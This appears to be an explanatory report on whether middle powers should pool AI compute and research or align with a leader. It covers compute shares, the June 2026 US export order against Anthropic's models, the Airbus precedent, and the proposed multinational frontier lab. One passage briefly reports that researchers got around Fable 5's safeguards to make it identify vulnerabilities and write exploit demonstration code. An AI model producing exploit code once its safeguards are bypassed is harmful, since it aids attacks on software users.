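# Pooling AI Compute and Research Among Middle Powers as an Alternative to Joining a Leader's Project

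## Middle powers, frontier AI and the choice they face

Firms in the United States and China build the strongest artificial intelligence models, and most of the specialised hardware behind those models is in the same two countries. Researchers and politicians in Europe, Canada and elsewhere have proposed that middle powers pool their hardware, money and scientists instead of each relying on one of the two. Middle powers are states such as France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which have real economic and technical capacity but cannot sustain development of the strongest models alone. Pooling can mean anything from sharing some data centres to running a common laboratory. The main alternative is to stay close to a leader, a state whose firms build the strongest models. Most writers mean the United States, though some also count China.

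### What a frontier model costs

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best performance available at the time. Developers train one by running a very large body of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program answers well. Using the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Both training and inference take compute, or computing power, which now comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips from the American firm Nvidia that would supply the same power.

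The case for pooling starts from the difference between training costs and inference costs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 researchers and policy specialists, explains that the cost of inference grows with the number of users in a country, while the cost of training is the same for a small market as for a large one. The developer also has to pay for training before it has any customers. The Blueprint gives projected costs of $1.1 billion for the leading training run of 2026 and $6.6 billion for that of 2028. Over the same two years, the projected price of the leading cluster of chips rises from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion.

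A developer with fewer users must recover more of its costs from each one. To recover $6.6 billion, a firm with 600 million users needs $11 from each, while a firm with 30 million needs $220. American companies that sell to the whole world resemble the larger firm, and a national laboratory serving one mid-sized country is in the smaller firm's position or a worse one. Sharing is attractive because copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so ten countries that split one training run each pay a tenth of the price and get the whole model.

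The final training run is also only part of the cost. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), an essay on what a middle-power frontier project would take, points out that developers use far more compute for experiments, for refining the model after its main training, and for running their own coding agents to speed up research. These costs hardly depend on the number of users either, which strengthens the case for sharing them but also raises the total the partners would have to split.

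### Who holds the compute

In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of global AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. In H100 equivalents, they gave the United States 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) 79,000 between them. The American and Chinese percentages come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a sample of 500 machines. Stanford HAI (2026) put total world capacity at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, about twelve times the sum of the three H100 figures above. A year's growth explains some of the difference, but the percentages are clearly more useful than the absolute numbers.

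The newest estimate by country is in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, which uses customs records. It reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for everyone else, compared with 10 per cent in the older estimate. The difference does not show that the rest of the world is catching up, because the older estimate counts known clusters and the new one counts chip shipments. "Everyone else" also includes the Gulf states and India. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise about the continent's future, assumes that Europe's current share is about 5 per cent, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. It forecasts that under present policy this share will rise briefly to 8 per cent in 2028 and fall back to slightly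 above 5 per cent by 2031.

China's share is harder to estimate than Europe's. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11 per cent when measured in gigawatts of power but about 5 per cent in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work.

The middle powers have less compute available to pool than their national shares suggest. The 75 per cent figure describes where machines are located, and their owners are often foreign. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden would count as European compute, but no European government could simply assign it to a joint project.

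The leaders also depend on others. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Several middle powers host chokepoints, which are stages of the supply chain that few suppliers control and that others cannot quickly replace.

### The cut-off of June 2026

European officials had worried for some time about a "kill switch", the US government's power to cut off foreign users of American technology, and in June 2026 the risk stopped being hypothetical.

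On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Allied governments then had some reason to feel included, because Anthropic had just announced that it would extend Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

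On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately required the company to have a licence before giving either of two models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies the letter as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

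The department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department uses such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. This letter was new in covering every foreigner on earth and in treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department took the opposite view of remote access to software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

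The letter gave national security as the reason, without details. Anthropic later gave its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check.

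According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order concerned foreign nationals, but the company disabled both models for all customers in order to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost Fable 5 too, while Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Two other accounts reflect the order's scope more than its effect. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, reported that the company had to cut off all users outside the United States, and Winter-Levy likewise writes of revoked foreign access.

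The unequal treatment was clearer when access was restored. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and the first to regain access were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. When the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the interval ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

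OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, received a milder version of the same treatment. On 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6, to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Winter-Levy writes that the government "barred" a public release, while OpenAI described a limited preview at the government's request. The preview excluded most Americans as well as most foreigners. Officials cleared the model in early July, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026).

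European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Politicians were blunter, and *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects many of their statements. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that others can shut off any infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to form a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom to pool compute. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) notes similar calls for home-grown AI from rivals who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders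 in the Netherlands.

Statements of this kind commit their makers to little, and the most concrete European measure proposed, a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, predated the order. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, dissented. She told Nolan that Europe would do better with smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that a lead of a few percentage points justified the cost of a race.

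Leicht thinks the order was not aimed at the allies. On this reading, the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, without seriously considering the effect abroad. That is plausible, given that American customers lost access too, but it is not very reassuring, because allies have less to bargain with when a measure was not directed at them.

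The episode shows that the US government can withdraw a frontier model within hours and is willing to do so. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do, since this one lasted less than three weeks and older models remained in service. More chips alone would not have helped, because a country with plenty of data centres but no comparable model of its own would still have lost access to the model.

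### The options

A middle power has roughly five ways to obtain advanced AI, and most countries will mix them.

A middle power can buy access to a leader's models, as nearly everyone does now. This costs little at the start and gives the buyer models close to the best available, for as long as the seller and its government allow it. Abecassis and colleagues describe the result as dependency, and the result of holding back from foreign systems as weakness.

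A middle power can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can switch off a copy already on a domestic server, although licences may restrict its use (Meta's Llama excludes most military applications) and the developer may not release the next version. Open models also lag behind the best systems. According to the Blueprint, the lag is about three months for some models on certain capabilities, and more than six months for released open models in general. How much this matters depends on what Winter-Levy and two co-authors call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. If the premium is small, downloading and adopting models quickly will serve most countries well, and an expensive joint project would add little. If it is large and progress is fast, the United States has the motive and the means to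 ration its best models.

A third option is to back a national company, which can aim for the frontier or settle for being a fast follower, a developer that stays a fairly steady number of months behind the frontier at lower cost. The strongest candidate in the EU is Mistral, a French firm that was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion in June 2026. That is about 60 per cent of the projected price of one leading cluster that year.

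Joining a leader's project can mean very different things. The loosest form is a supply-chain pact such as Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the production of chips. A closer tie is guaranteed access to models, perhaps in tiers based on how much Washington trusts each ally. Hosting the leader's hardware, as the United Arab Emirates is doing with American companies in Abu Dhabi, is closer still. The closest form would be shared control of a single development effort, in which allies contribute money, chips or researchers and get a vote on what to train, when to release it and whom to serve. The looser forms give allies no such vote. Britain belonged to Pax Silica in June 2026, but British users still lost access to Fable 5.

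Finally, middle powers can pool with one another. A modest pool might share data centres or the cost of preparing data. The most ambitious version is a joint frontier laboratory, one organisation that several middle powers own or fund and that tries to build frontier models. Pooling in some form has already moved beyond internal proposals. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission announced a joint research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI).

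Opinions on whether to go down this road divide on four questions:

- Could a pool reach the frontier, or would it spend tens or hundreds of billions to remain behind?
- Would the members stay together once the United States offered one of them chips, investment or privileged access to leave?
- Would a pool improve its members' bargaining position with the leaders, even if its models were second-best?
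- Would another serious developer make a global agreement on AI harder to reach, or easier?

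## Airbus as a precedent for lagging countries that combine

European governments created Airbus by pooling money and engineers to enter an industry that American firms dominated. In 1970 Boeing held 60 per cent of the world market for commercial aircraft and Douglas, also American, held 26 per cent, according to *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, a sympathetic case study from the American think tank American Compass. By 2019 Airbus had passed Boeing as the largest aerospace company by revenue. Advocates of a common AI developer often cite the case. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) is named after the company and proposes joining national laboratories and companies in one public enterprise.

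### How the partners built an airliner

In the mid-1960s European aircraft manufacturers were losing what market they had. British and French deliveries fell by half between 1960 and 1967, according to the magazine history *How Airbus took off* (Works in Progress, 2025). Their American rivals could reuse technology from military contracts (nearly every later airliner copied the swept wing of a Boeing bomber), and the US export credit agency offered European airlines discounted loans if they bought American aircraft.

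France, Britain and West Germany set up a working group in 1965, and in 1967 the three governments agreed to pay the whole cost of developing a wide-body airliner, which became the A300. The first design had 300 seats and an expensive Rolls-Royce engine. Roger Béteille, who led the programme, spent a lot of time with prospective customers. When Air France and Lufthansa made clear that they wanted something smaller, the team cut the design to between 225 and 250 seats, which allowed it to use a cheaper American engine. According to Works in Progress, that choice led Britain to withdraw in April 1969. France and West Germany signed an agreement without it the following month.

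Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wing, stayed in the project as a subcontractor, using its own money and a loan from the West German government. For about ten years it made a vital part of an aircraft that the British government had declined to back. Britain rejoined as a full partner in 1979, with a smaller stake than it could have had at the start.

In 1970 the partners set up Airbus Industrie as a *groupement d'intérêt économique* (GIE), a French legal form for companies that want to run one activity together and otherwise remain separate. The members of a GIE keep their own factories and staff, and share liability for its debts. Airbus Industrie handled design, purchasing and marketing, while the members built the parts and charged it for them. After Spain joined and Britain returned, Aérospatiale of France and Deutsche Airbus each held 37.9 per cent, British Aerospace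 20 per cent and CASA of Spain 4.2 per cent.

As an owner, each member of the GIE wanted cheap aircraft, but as a supplier it gained by charging more for its own part. GIEs did not have to publish full accounts, so outsiders could not see what an Airbus cost to make.

Béteille and the production director, Felix Kracht, divided the work by country. French firms made the cockpit, the control systems and the lower centre of the fuselage, and German firms made other fuselage sections. Britain's Hawker Siddeley made the wings, the Dutch made the wings' moving parts, and the Spanish made the horizontal tailplane. This division has lasted with minor changes. Every government could point to factories at home, but none could redesign the aircraft to suit its own suppliers. Works in Progress attributes the company's success mainly to this central authority and to Béteille's attention to customers.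 Béteille made English the official language and banned metric measurements because Airbus would have to sell in the United States.

The A300 sold poorly everywhere for several years. It entered service with Air France in 1974, just after an oil shock had raised airlines' costs and made them less willing to experiment. Jopp and Spoerer call the start disappointing in *How Political Were Airbus and Boeing Sales in the 1970s and 1980s?* From late 1975, Airbus went more than a year without an order, and finished aircraft stood unsold at Toulouse. State-owned airlines such as Air France were the main early buyers, and even their fleets remained mostly Boeing.

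American airlines remembered poor after-sales service on an earlier French jet, so Airbus's salespeople played down the A300's European origins. They kept the French and German embassies out of the campaign and told customers that a third of the aircraft's value came from American components, more than from any single European partner. In 1977 Eastern Airlines took four A300s and three spare engines on trial for one dollar, an offer that a private company without state backing could hardly have made. Eastern liked the aircraft's low fuel consumption and low noise, and its order the next year gave Airbus a foothold in the American market.

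The A320, a smaller aircraft for short and medium routes, followed in 1988. It was the first airliner with full digital fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers instead of pulling cables. It arrived as airlines wanted to replace Boeing 727s and Douglas DC-9s that had flown for more than two decades. Airbus became profitable in the mid-1990s, nearly thirty years after the governments' first agreement.

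The partners did not turn Airbus into a single company until 2001. The French, German and Spanish members had merged the year before into a group called EADS, which took 80 per cent of the new company, and Britain's BAE Systems held the rest until 2006. Airbus caught up while it was still a fairly loose partnership with a strong centre, before it became the integrated firm that people usually have in mind when they propose an "Airbus for AI".

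### Launch aid

Governments paid for much of the development through launch aid, a loan tied to a particular aircraft model. The partners first agreed on a design, a budget and a sales forecast. Each government then lent its own firm money for that firm's share of the work. The firm received the money in the years before the first delivery, when private lenders would have been most wary, and repaid a set amount for each aircraft delivered. If the model sold well, the state recovered the loan with interest and often collected a royalty on later sales, but if it sold badly, the state lost whatever had not been repaid.

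Suppose a government lends Airbus €1 billion, to be repaid at €2.5 million for each of the first 500 aircraft sold. If Airbus sells all 500, the government gets €1.25 billion. If it sells only 200, the government gets €500 million and loses half the loan, before counting interest. Launch aid is therefore closer to buying a stake in an aircraft than to ordinary lending. The three states carried all the development risk under the first agreement, but the companies had to provide more of the money for later programmes themselves.

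Europe and the United States never agreed on how much public money went into Airbus. American officials counted about $18 billion of subsidised financing over the decades, including some $15 billion of launch aid, while Airbus pointed to the loans it had repaid and the royalties it had paid on successful models. Both claims can be true, because a loan repaid in full still contains a subsidy if no bank would have lent on the same terms. Few banks would accept terms under which they lost their money if an airliner sold poorly.

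### Who gained and who lost

Economists treat aircraft as a textbook case for strategic trade policy, the theory of how a subsidy can move profits from one country to another. In a market with room for only one profitable manufacturer, suppose a firm earns 10 if it builds alone, but two firms lose 1 each if both build. With Boeing already there, nobody else enters. If European governments pay their own firm 2 to build, it earns 1 even if Boeing stays, so it will build. Boeing would then lose 1 by staying, so it does better to leave. The European firm collects 12, including 2 from taxpayers, and Europe is 10 better off. But if Washington offers Boeing the same subsidy, both firms build and earn 1 each, while each side's taxpayers spend 2.

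Boeing stayed in the real market, so the question is whether there was enough profit for two firms. Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*, studied this with a calibrated simulation. In this method, economists model costs and demand, set the unknown values so that the model reproduces the observed market, and then rerun it without the firm being studied. Neven and Seabright estimated that Airbus would earn a comfortable rate of return on the public money that launched it, but that most of the benefit came from profits Boeing would otherwise have made.

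Passengers and airlines gained only a little. A third manufacturer pushed prices down, but it also split production, so each firm built fewer of each model at a higher cost per aircraft. Airbus also weakened the second American producer, McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997. Seabright (2005), in *National and European Champions*, doubted that the US Justice Department would have allowed that takeover without competition from Airbus. On that view, part of Europe's spending went to replacing one rival to Boeing with another.

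The simulation depends on its cost estimates, and Seabright conceded that the reliable accounts needed for a rigorous answer did not exist. Nobody had contested the estimate in the ten years since, and Airbus's commercial record had been consistent with it. The result is encouraging for AI because it shows that a late, subsidised entrant can earn its money back. But the return depended on a very profitable leader whose profits could shift to Europe. The calculation also left out the value of security of supply, which since June 2026 has been the main thing middle powers want from a pool. A joint AI developer could therefore be worth having even if it lost money.

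Seabright's broader worry was that governments are worse than private firms at ending projects that go wrong. He found no evidence that politicians choose projects worse than private executives do, and cited Enron and WorldCom to show how badly executives can choose. But voters and lobbies make it painful to close a public project, so governments tend to wait until it has failed spectacularly. Waiting holds back the economy, because a good deal of economic progress comes from closing things down. In one study he cited, half the growth of labour productivity in British manufacturing from 1980 to 1992 came from more productive plants replacing less productive ones. Seabright thought that if national champions had dominated computing in the 1970s, everyone would still be using mainframes.

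In the same article he said that the quarrel between France and Germany over the nationality of Airbus's chief executive did not inspire confidence. He soon had a better example in the A380, a double-decker with room for more than 800 passengers. He returned to the subject in *The Hidden Costs of Political Sponsorship of Industrial Firms* (2011), which Tan and colleagues cite as a source on the aircraft's failure.

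Some of the A380's problems came from how the countries shared the work. By October 2006, wiring difficulties at the Hamburg factory had put production two years behind, and Airbus expected to deliver one aircraft the following year instead of nine, according to Aviation Strategy's *Airbus*. John Leahy, the company's former sales chief, recalled in AirlineRatings' *Leahy* that the French and German design teams had produced incompatible systems, with wiring harnesses that did not connect properly. EADS, the parent company, had one German and one French chief executive at the time, and an article for the business school IESE (2011) criticized it for keeping both even after the crisis had begun. Christian Streiff, then head of Airbus, estimated in the Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* that the company would need ten years to get back to Boeing's level of efficiency.

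Politics does not explain all of the A380's losses. Leahy believes the aircraft would have succeeded without the mistakes. Works in Progress disagrees, because by 2007 passengers were willing to pay more for direct flights, which suited smaller aircraft. Airbus never came close to recovering the $25 billion it had spent on development. Private firms misjudge markets too. Lockheed lost billions on an airliner in the 1970s, but it then left the business. The incompatible wiring is more worrying for a joint AI laboratory, because it showed that the partners' engineering teams were still separate after the partners merged into one company in 2001.

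### What Airbus did to bargaining with the United States

At first, the Americans made no concessions to the consortium. Boeing and Lockheed tried to use antitrust rules to shut it out of the US market, and Airbus had to outmanoeuvre them in Washington. The first general agreement on trade in civil aircraft, which removed tariffs on aircraft and parts, came in 1979, shortly after Eastern placed its order.

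Serious talks about subsidies came later still. In 1992 the European Community and the United States agreed to limit direct government support to 33 per cent of the cost of developing a new airliner, and to require companies to repay it within 17 years. The agreement also limited indirect support, chiefly the benefit American manufacturers got from military and space research, to 3 per cent of the civil aircraft industry's annual turnover. At about this time Airbus had 30 to 35 per cent of the market.

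The bargain lasted twelve years. In 2004 the United States withdrew and brought a case against European launch aid at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the European Union brought one against American support for Boeing. The WTO found unlawful subsidies on both sides. In *United States measures affecting trade in large civil aircraft second complaint*, Neven and Sykes (2014) criticized arguments about the harm from such subsidies for overlooking that airlines negotiate each large order separately. If Boeing would have been the cheaper bidder anyway, a subsidy makes the sale more profitable for Boeing but leaves Airbus no worse off. Airbus is harmed only when the contest is close enough for the subsidy to change the winner or push down the price.

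In 2019 the WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 it authorised European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. In June 2021 the two sides suspended these tariffs for five years and promised to work together on unfair competition from elsewhere, by which they mainly meant China. A common rival therefore helped bring about the truce, as did exhaustion after seventeen years of litigation.

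The order of events suggests that Airbus's aircraft sales, rather than pooling itself, led the United States to negotiate. The consortium was 22 years old when the 1992 agreement came, and by then it was winning orders away from Boeing every year. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France agreed to build in 1962, was also a joint European project with plenty of state money, but it found almost no customers. The United States restricted its landings on grounds of noise. The French suspected commercial motives, but the joint effort gave them little power to do anything about the restrictions.

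Airbus's sales would not have happened without pooling, since no single European manufacturer looked able to develop and market a competitive wide-body jet. Pooling seems to have been necessary for Airbus's bargaining power but far from sufficient. An AI pool might get Washington's attention earlier, because Washington treats advanced models as a security matter and could worry about one that had no customers. The Airbus case provides no evidence either way on that.

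In the negotiations, the United States and Europe each wanted to restrain the other's aircraft subsidies. Neither was asking for access to the other's product, because Boeing was always willing to sell to Europeans. A middle power that wants guaranteed use of American AI models is asking for something Airbus never had to obtain.

### How much of this carries over to AI

The largest difference between aerospace and AI is speed. Airbus took seven years to get from the 1967 agreement to an aircraft in service, and competing airliners were still on sale when it arrived. Tan and colleagues, who favour the analogy, contrast product timelines of decades in aerospace with quarterly releases in AI. At that rate, a pool that took seven years to produce its first model would enter the market 28 releases late. An aircraft design also keeps earning money for a long time, and the A320 family is still in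 widespread use, whereas Tan and colleagues suggest writing off a public AI utility's infrastructure in two or three years.

The cost of entry also rises much faster in AI than it did in airliners. By the estimate Tan and colleagues use, the Boeing 747 cost the equivalent of $10 billion to $20 billion in today's money to develop in the late 1960s. The far larger A380 cost about $25 billion a generation later, so the cost of developing a large airliner grew by a factor of perhaps two and a half at most in over thirty years. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading AI training run will rise sixfold between 2026 and 2028. European governments could agree on a budget for the A300 and expect it to remain roughly sufficient. An AI pool would have to agree on a larger budget almost every year or fall behind.

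Fast cycles do help a latecomer by limiting the damage from a bad generation. Airbus was committed to the A380 for well over a decade, whereas an AI developer that trains a poor model can try again within months if it still has the chips. Copying is also easier, because a new AI developer can start from an open-weight model, while nobody in 1965 could build on a Boeing 707 in the same way. This makes it much cheaper to get near the frontier, but it also makes being there less valuable, since everyone else can download the same model.

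The two cases look most alike in their reliance on American suppliers. Béteille chose an American engine over a British one and accepted the loss of a founding member as a result. A pool that insisted on European chips from the start would make the mistake he avoided. American content also helped politically, because Frank Borman, the head of Eastern Air Lines and a former astronaut, could publicly defend the A300 as an American aircraft. Nvidia would have a similar interest in defending a consortium that spent billions on its chips.

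Airbus had alternatives for engines, though, since Rolls-Royce made them in Britain and General Electric competed with Pratt & Whitney in the United States. A pool would depend on TSMC for the most advanced AI chips, and the US government already controls their export. The engine makers also welcomed another customer, while a pool buying chips in a shortage would bid against the American developers it hoped to catch up with.

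Even in aircraft, allies could not be sure that the leader would supply them. In 1972 the US government refused General Electric a licence to share engine technology with the French company Snecma, because the core of the engine came from a bomber programme. The following year, Presidents Nixon and Pompidou agreed that General Electric would make the core in the United States and ship it to France, which protected the technology. The resulting engine later powered many A320s. The episode suggests that an ally can win an exception by asking at the highest level. But it concerned one component of one product, and France had time to wait for an answer, whereas an AI developer that lost a year's supply of chips would miss several generations of models.

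Buyers keep the engines and chips they have already bought. In this respect, a pool that ran its own models on American chips would be much safer than users of Fable 5 were in June 2026. If Washington stopped new deliveries and support, the pool would slowly fall behind, but its existing models would keep running.

Airlines had a strong reason to want Airbus to survive, since they would all have had to pay whatever a single remaining manufacturer charged. In 2006, during the A380 crisis, the president of Airbus's largest customer, an aircraft leasing company, told the Los Angeles Times that "we need two strong healthy players". There were also few buyers, and European governments owned some of them, so those governments could help arrange the first orders.

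AI customers are already in a better position than airlines were. They can choose between several American companies and a range of open-weight models, and switching usually takes far less effort than retraining pilots and mechanics. A new supplier from the middle powers would add little competition on price. It could offer protection from American export orders, which some customers now have reason to pay for, but probably not most. The record of European products is discouraging. Tan and colleagues cite figures showing that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the French market in mid-2025. They conclude that governments will have to concentrate on supply, because demand for AI is spread over hundreds of millions of people. Yet the A300 survived its first years on guaranteed demand, and the nearest equivalent would be for ministries, hospitals and armed forces to commit to buying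 the pool's models. Tan and colleagues suggest such commitments elsewhere in their paper, and the Airbus evidence indicates that they should give them more weight.

It is also uncertain whether frontier AI is the sort of technology that governments can pursue at all. Seabright gave three reasons why aircraft suited state sponsorship. The fixed costs are high, the cost of each unit falls sharply as production grows, and the products differ less from one another than cars or precision instruments do. An entrant in such an industry needs focus and commitment more than flexibility. Airlines want planes that carry a given number of people a given distance safely on as little fuel as possible, and unlimited funding helps a great deal in building them. Seabright contrasted aircraft with biotechnology, consumer goods and most kinds of software, where firms come and go and have to respond to surprises.

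Frontier models fit Seabright's description of aircraft better than his description of software, because their costs have the structure he attributes to aircraft and developers have made much of their progress by spending more on compute. But Seabright noted that successful aerospace firms tend to be large and to change little over time, while an AI developer may have to change its methods halfway through a budget cycle. Tan and colleagues accept this, and say that an entrant would have to resemble a research laboratory more than a traditional manufacturer. They also want milestones, a planned shutdown if the project fails, and no permanent national quotas for the work. These are sensible answers to Seabright, but ruling out permanent quotas would remove an assurance that helped keep governments committed to Airbus. They knew that the wings or the tailplane would always come from their own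 factories.

Airbus was also lucky in its competitors. Lockheed gave up on airliners, McDonnell Douglas disappeared, and Boeing's managers shifted their focus from engineering to cost-cutting; two fatal crashes followed in 2018 and 2019. Works in Progress lists this luck as one reason Airbus's success is hard to repeat. Airbus was profitable before the worst of Boeing's troubles, so it didn't need them to survive, but without them it might never have taken first place. The leading American AI developers face strong competition from one another and from China. If one grew careless, it would probably lose its customers to another leader before a consortium of middle powers could win them.

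## The case for a joint frontier laboratory

The best case for a joint AI laboratory does not depend on it selling as well as Airbus, which it might never do. Its supporters argue that a country without its own frontier model will eventually have to accept whatever terms the owners of such models offer. Abecassis and colleagues, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published their Blueprint in November 2025 and believe that middle powers can build such a model together. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is sceptical. He wrote *The Moonshot* just after Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 to give an honest estimate of the project's cost, and he expected some readers to take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the plan is absurd.

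### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues start from a dilemma between dependency and weakness. If a country builds its economy and public services on American or Chinese models, it depends on a supplier that can copy sensitive data, degrade the service, withhold the best capabilities or cut the country off. Every application also inherits the developer's choices about the model's values. If the country instead uses little foreign AI, it falls behind as other countries' companies, laboratories and armed forces improve faster. The gap then widens once the leaders use their models to speed up AI research.

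They think the danger is greater in government than in business. A company can change suppliers if the terms get worse, but citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or public health service that runs on a foreign model.

The cut-off seven months later was the kind of harm they had in mind. Still, the dilemma is less strict than they make it sound, since a country can choose how dependent to be. For example, a hospital could use an American model for most of its work and keep an open-weight one in reserve. Whether that arrangement is good enough depends on the frontier premium.

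The Blueprint compares four strategies in a table that its authors adapted from Tan and colleagues, adding an assessment of the multinational partnership. In condensed form:

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes, but several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No, the supplier can deny service or limit licences | Low cost at the start, high dependency later |
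| Adopt open models | No, more than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Partly, some foreign dependence remains | Low direct cost |
| Back national champions | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partly, and firms may need a lot of foreign capital | Expensive for each country, with duplicated infrastructure |
| Multinational partnership | Achievable with pooled resources and well-chosen research | Yes, through collective governance and guaranteed access | Shared costs and economies of scale |

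The partnership is rated best in every column, but the comparison is not quite fair. The other strategies are described as they work now, faults included, while the partnership is described as it would work if it went well. According to a note to the table, every strategy needs computing power, which in practice means American-designed chips. The partnership would replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. That is probably a good exchange, but it would provide less sovereignty than the table suggests.

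### Why not download a model, or follow from behind?

Open-weight models and fast followers offer most of the benefit for much less money. Abecassis and colleagues accept that these may be enough for many commercial uses, but give four reasons why governments should not rely on them.

The legal reason is that defence planners should not build on a model whose licence forbids them to use it. This is the weakest of the four reasons, since a ministry can pick a model with a more permissive licence.

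The national security argument is much better. In 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give dangerous help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Once open-weight models approach the same level, security agencies will have a strong reason to stop developers from publishing them, as governments earlier restricted nuclear technology and cryptography. Closed models would then keep improving while the best available open-weight models did not. The events of June 2026 make it easier to believe that Washington would restrict publication, although its orders then concerned closed models. Beijing would have to restrict it too, since Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models.

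Their economic argument is that frontier AI tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. The developer with the most users spreads its training costs most widely, and so has the most money for its next model. They cite the $500 billion announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic as evidence that leaders expect lasting advantages, though investors can be wrong. The argument also counts against the partnership, because a market in which leaders pull away is a bad one to enter late. Their best answer to this objection is that the partnership would have no shareholders to satisfy, so its members could keep paying even if it never made money.

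Finally, they argue that following the leaders gets more expensive over time. Leaders earn money from each new capability and spend it on the next, while the follower's government has to keep paying subsidies. The follower's whole economy also works with second-rate tools. If AI systems come to match the best human researchers at AI development, the owner of the best system will also improve its AI fastest.

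Leicht illustrates this last point with coding agents, AI programs that write and run software with little supervision. These agents already do much of the daily work in a frontier laboratory. A follower has to use its own weaker agents or buy whatever the leaders will sell, and Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for frontier development. Leicht concludes that a permanent follower would never have agents good enough to keep up.

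### The Blueprint's design

The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would have a few core sites rather than one in every member country, because researchers need a critical mass of colleagues around them. Countries without a core site could still contribute computing power from home. The French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which several centres train a shared model while each keeps control of its own data. Abecassis and colleagues admit that compute in one place will still have some performance advantage. They would let the partnership rent foreign compute at first, but want it to move quickly to machines that its members own and host.

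Members could contribute money, computing time, data or staff. In a proposal guided by the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a member's access and licensing rights could grow with its contribution. The founders would decide whether to license the finished models, run them centrally for everyone or publish them. They would also need rules for sharing trade secrets, which matter more than patents in this field because leading developers avoid disclosing how their methods work.

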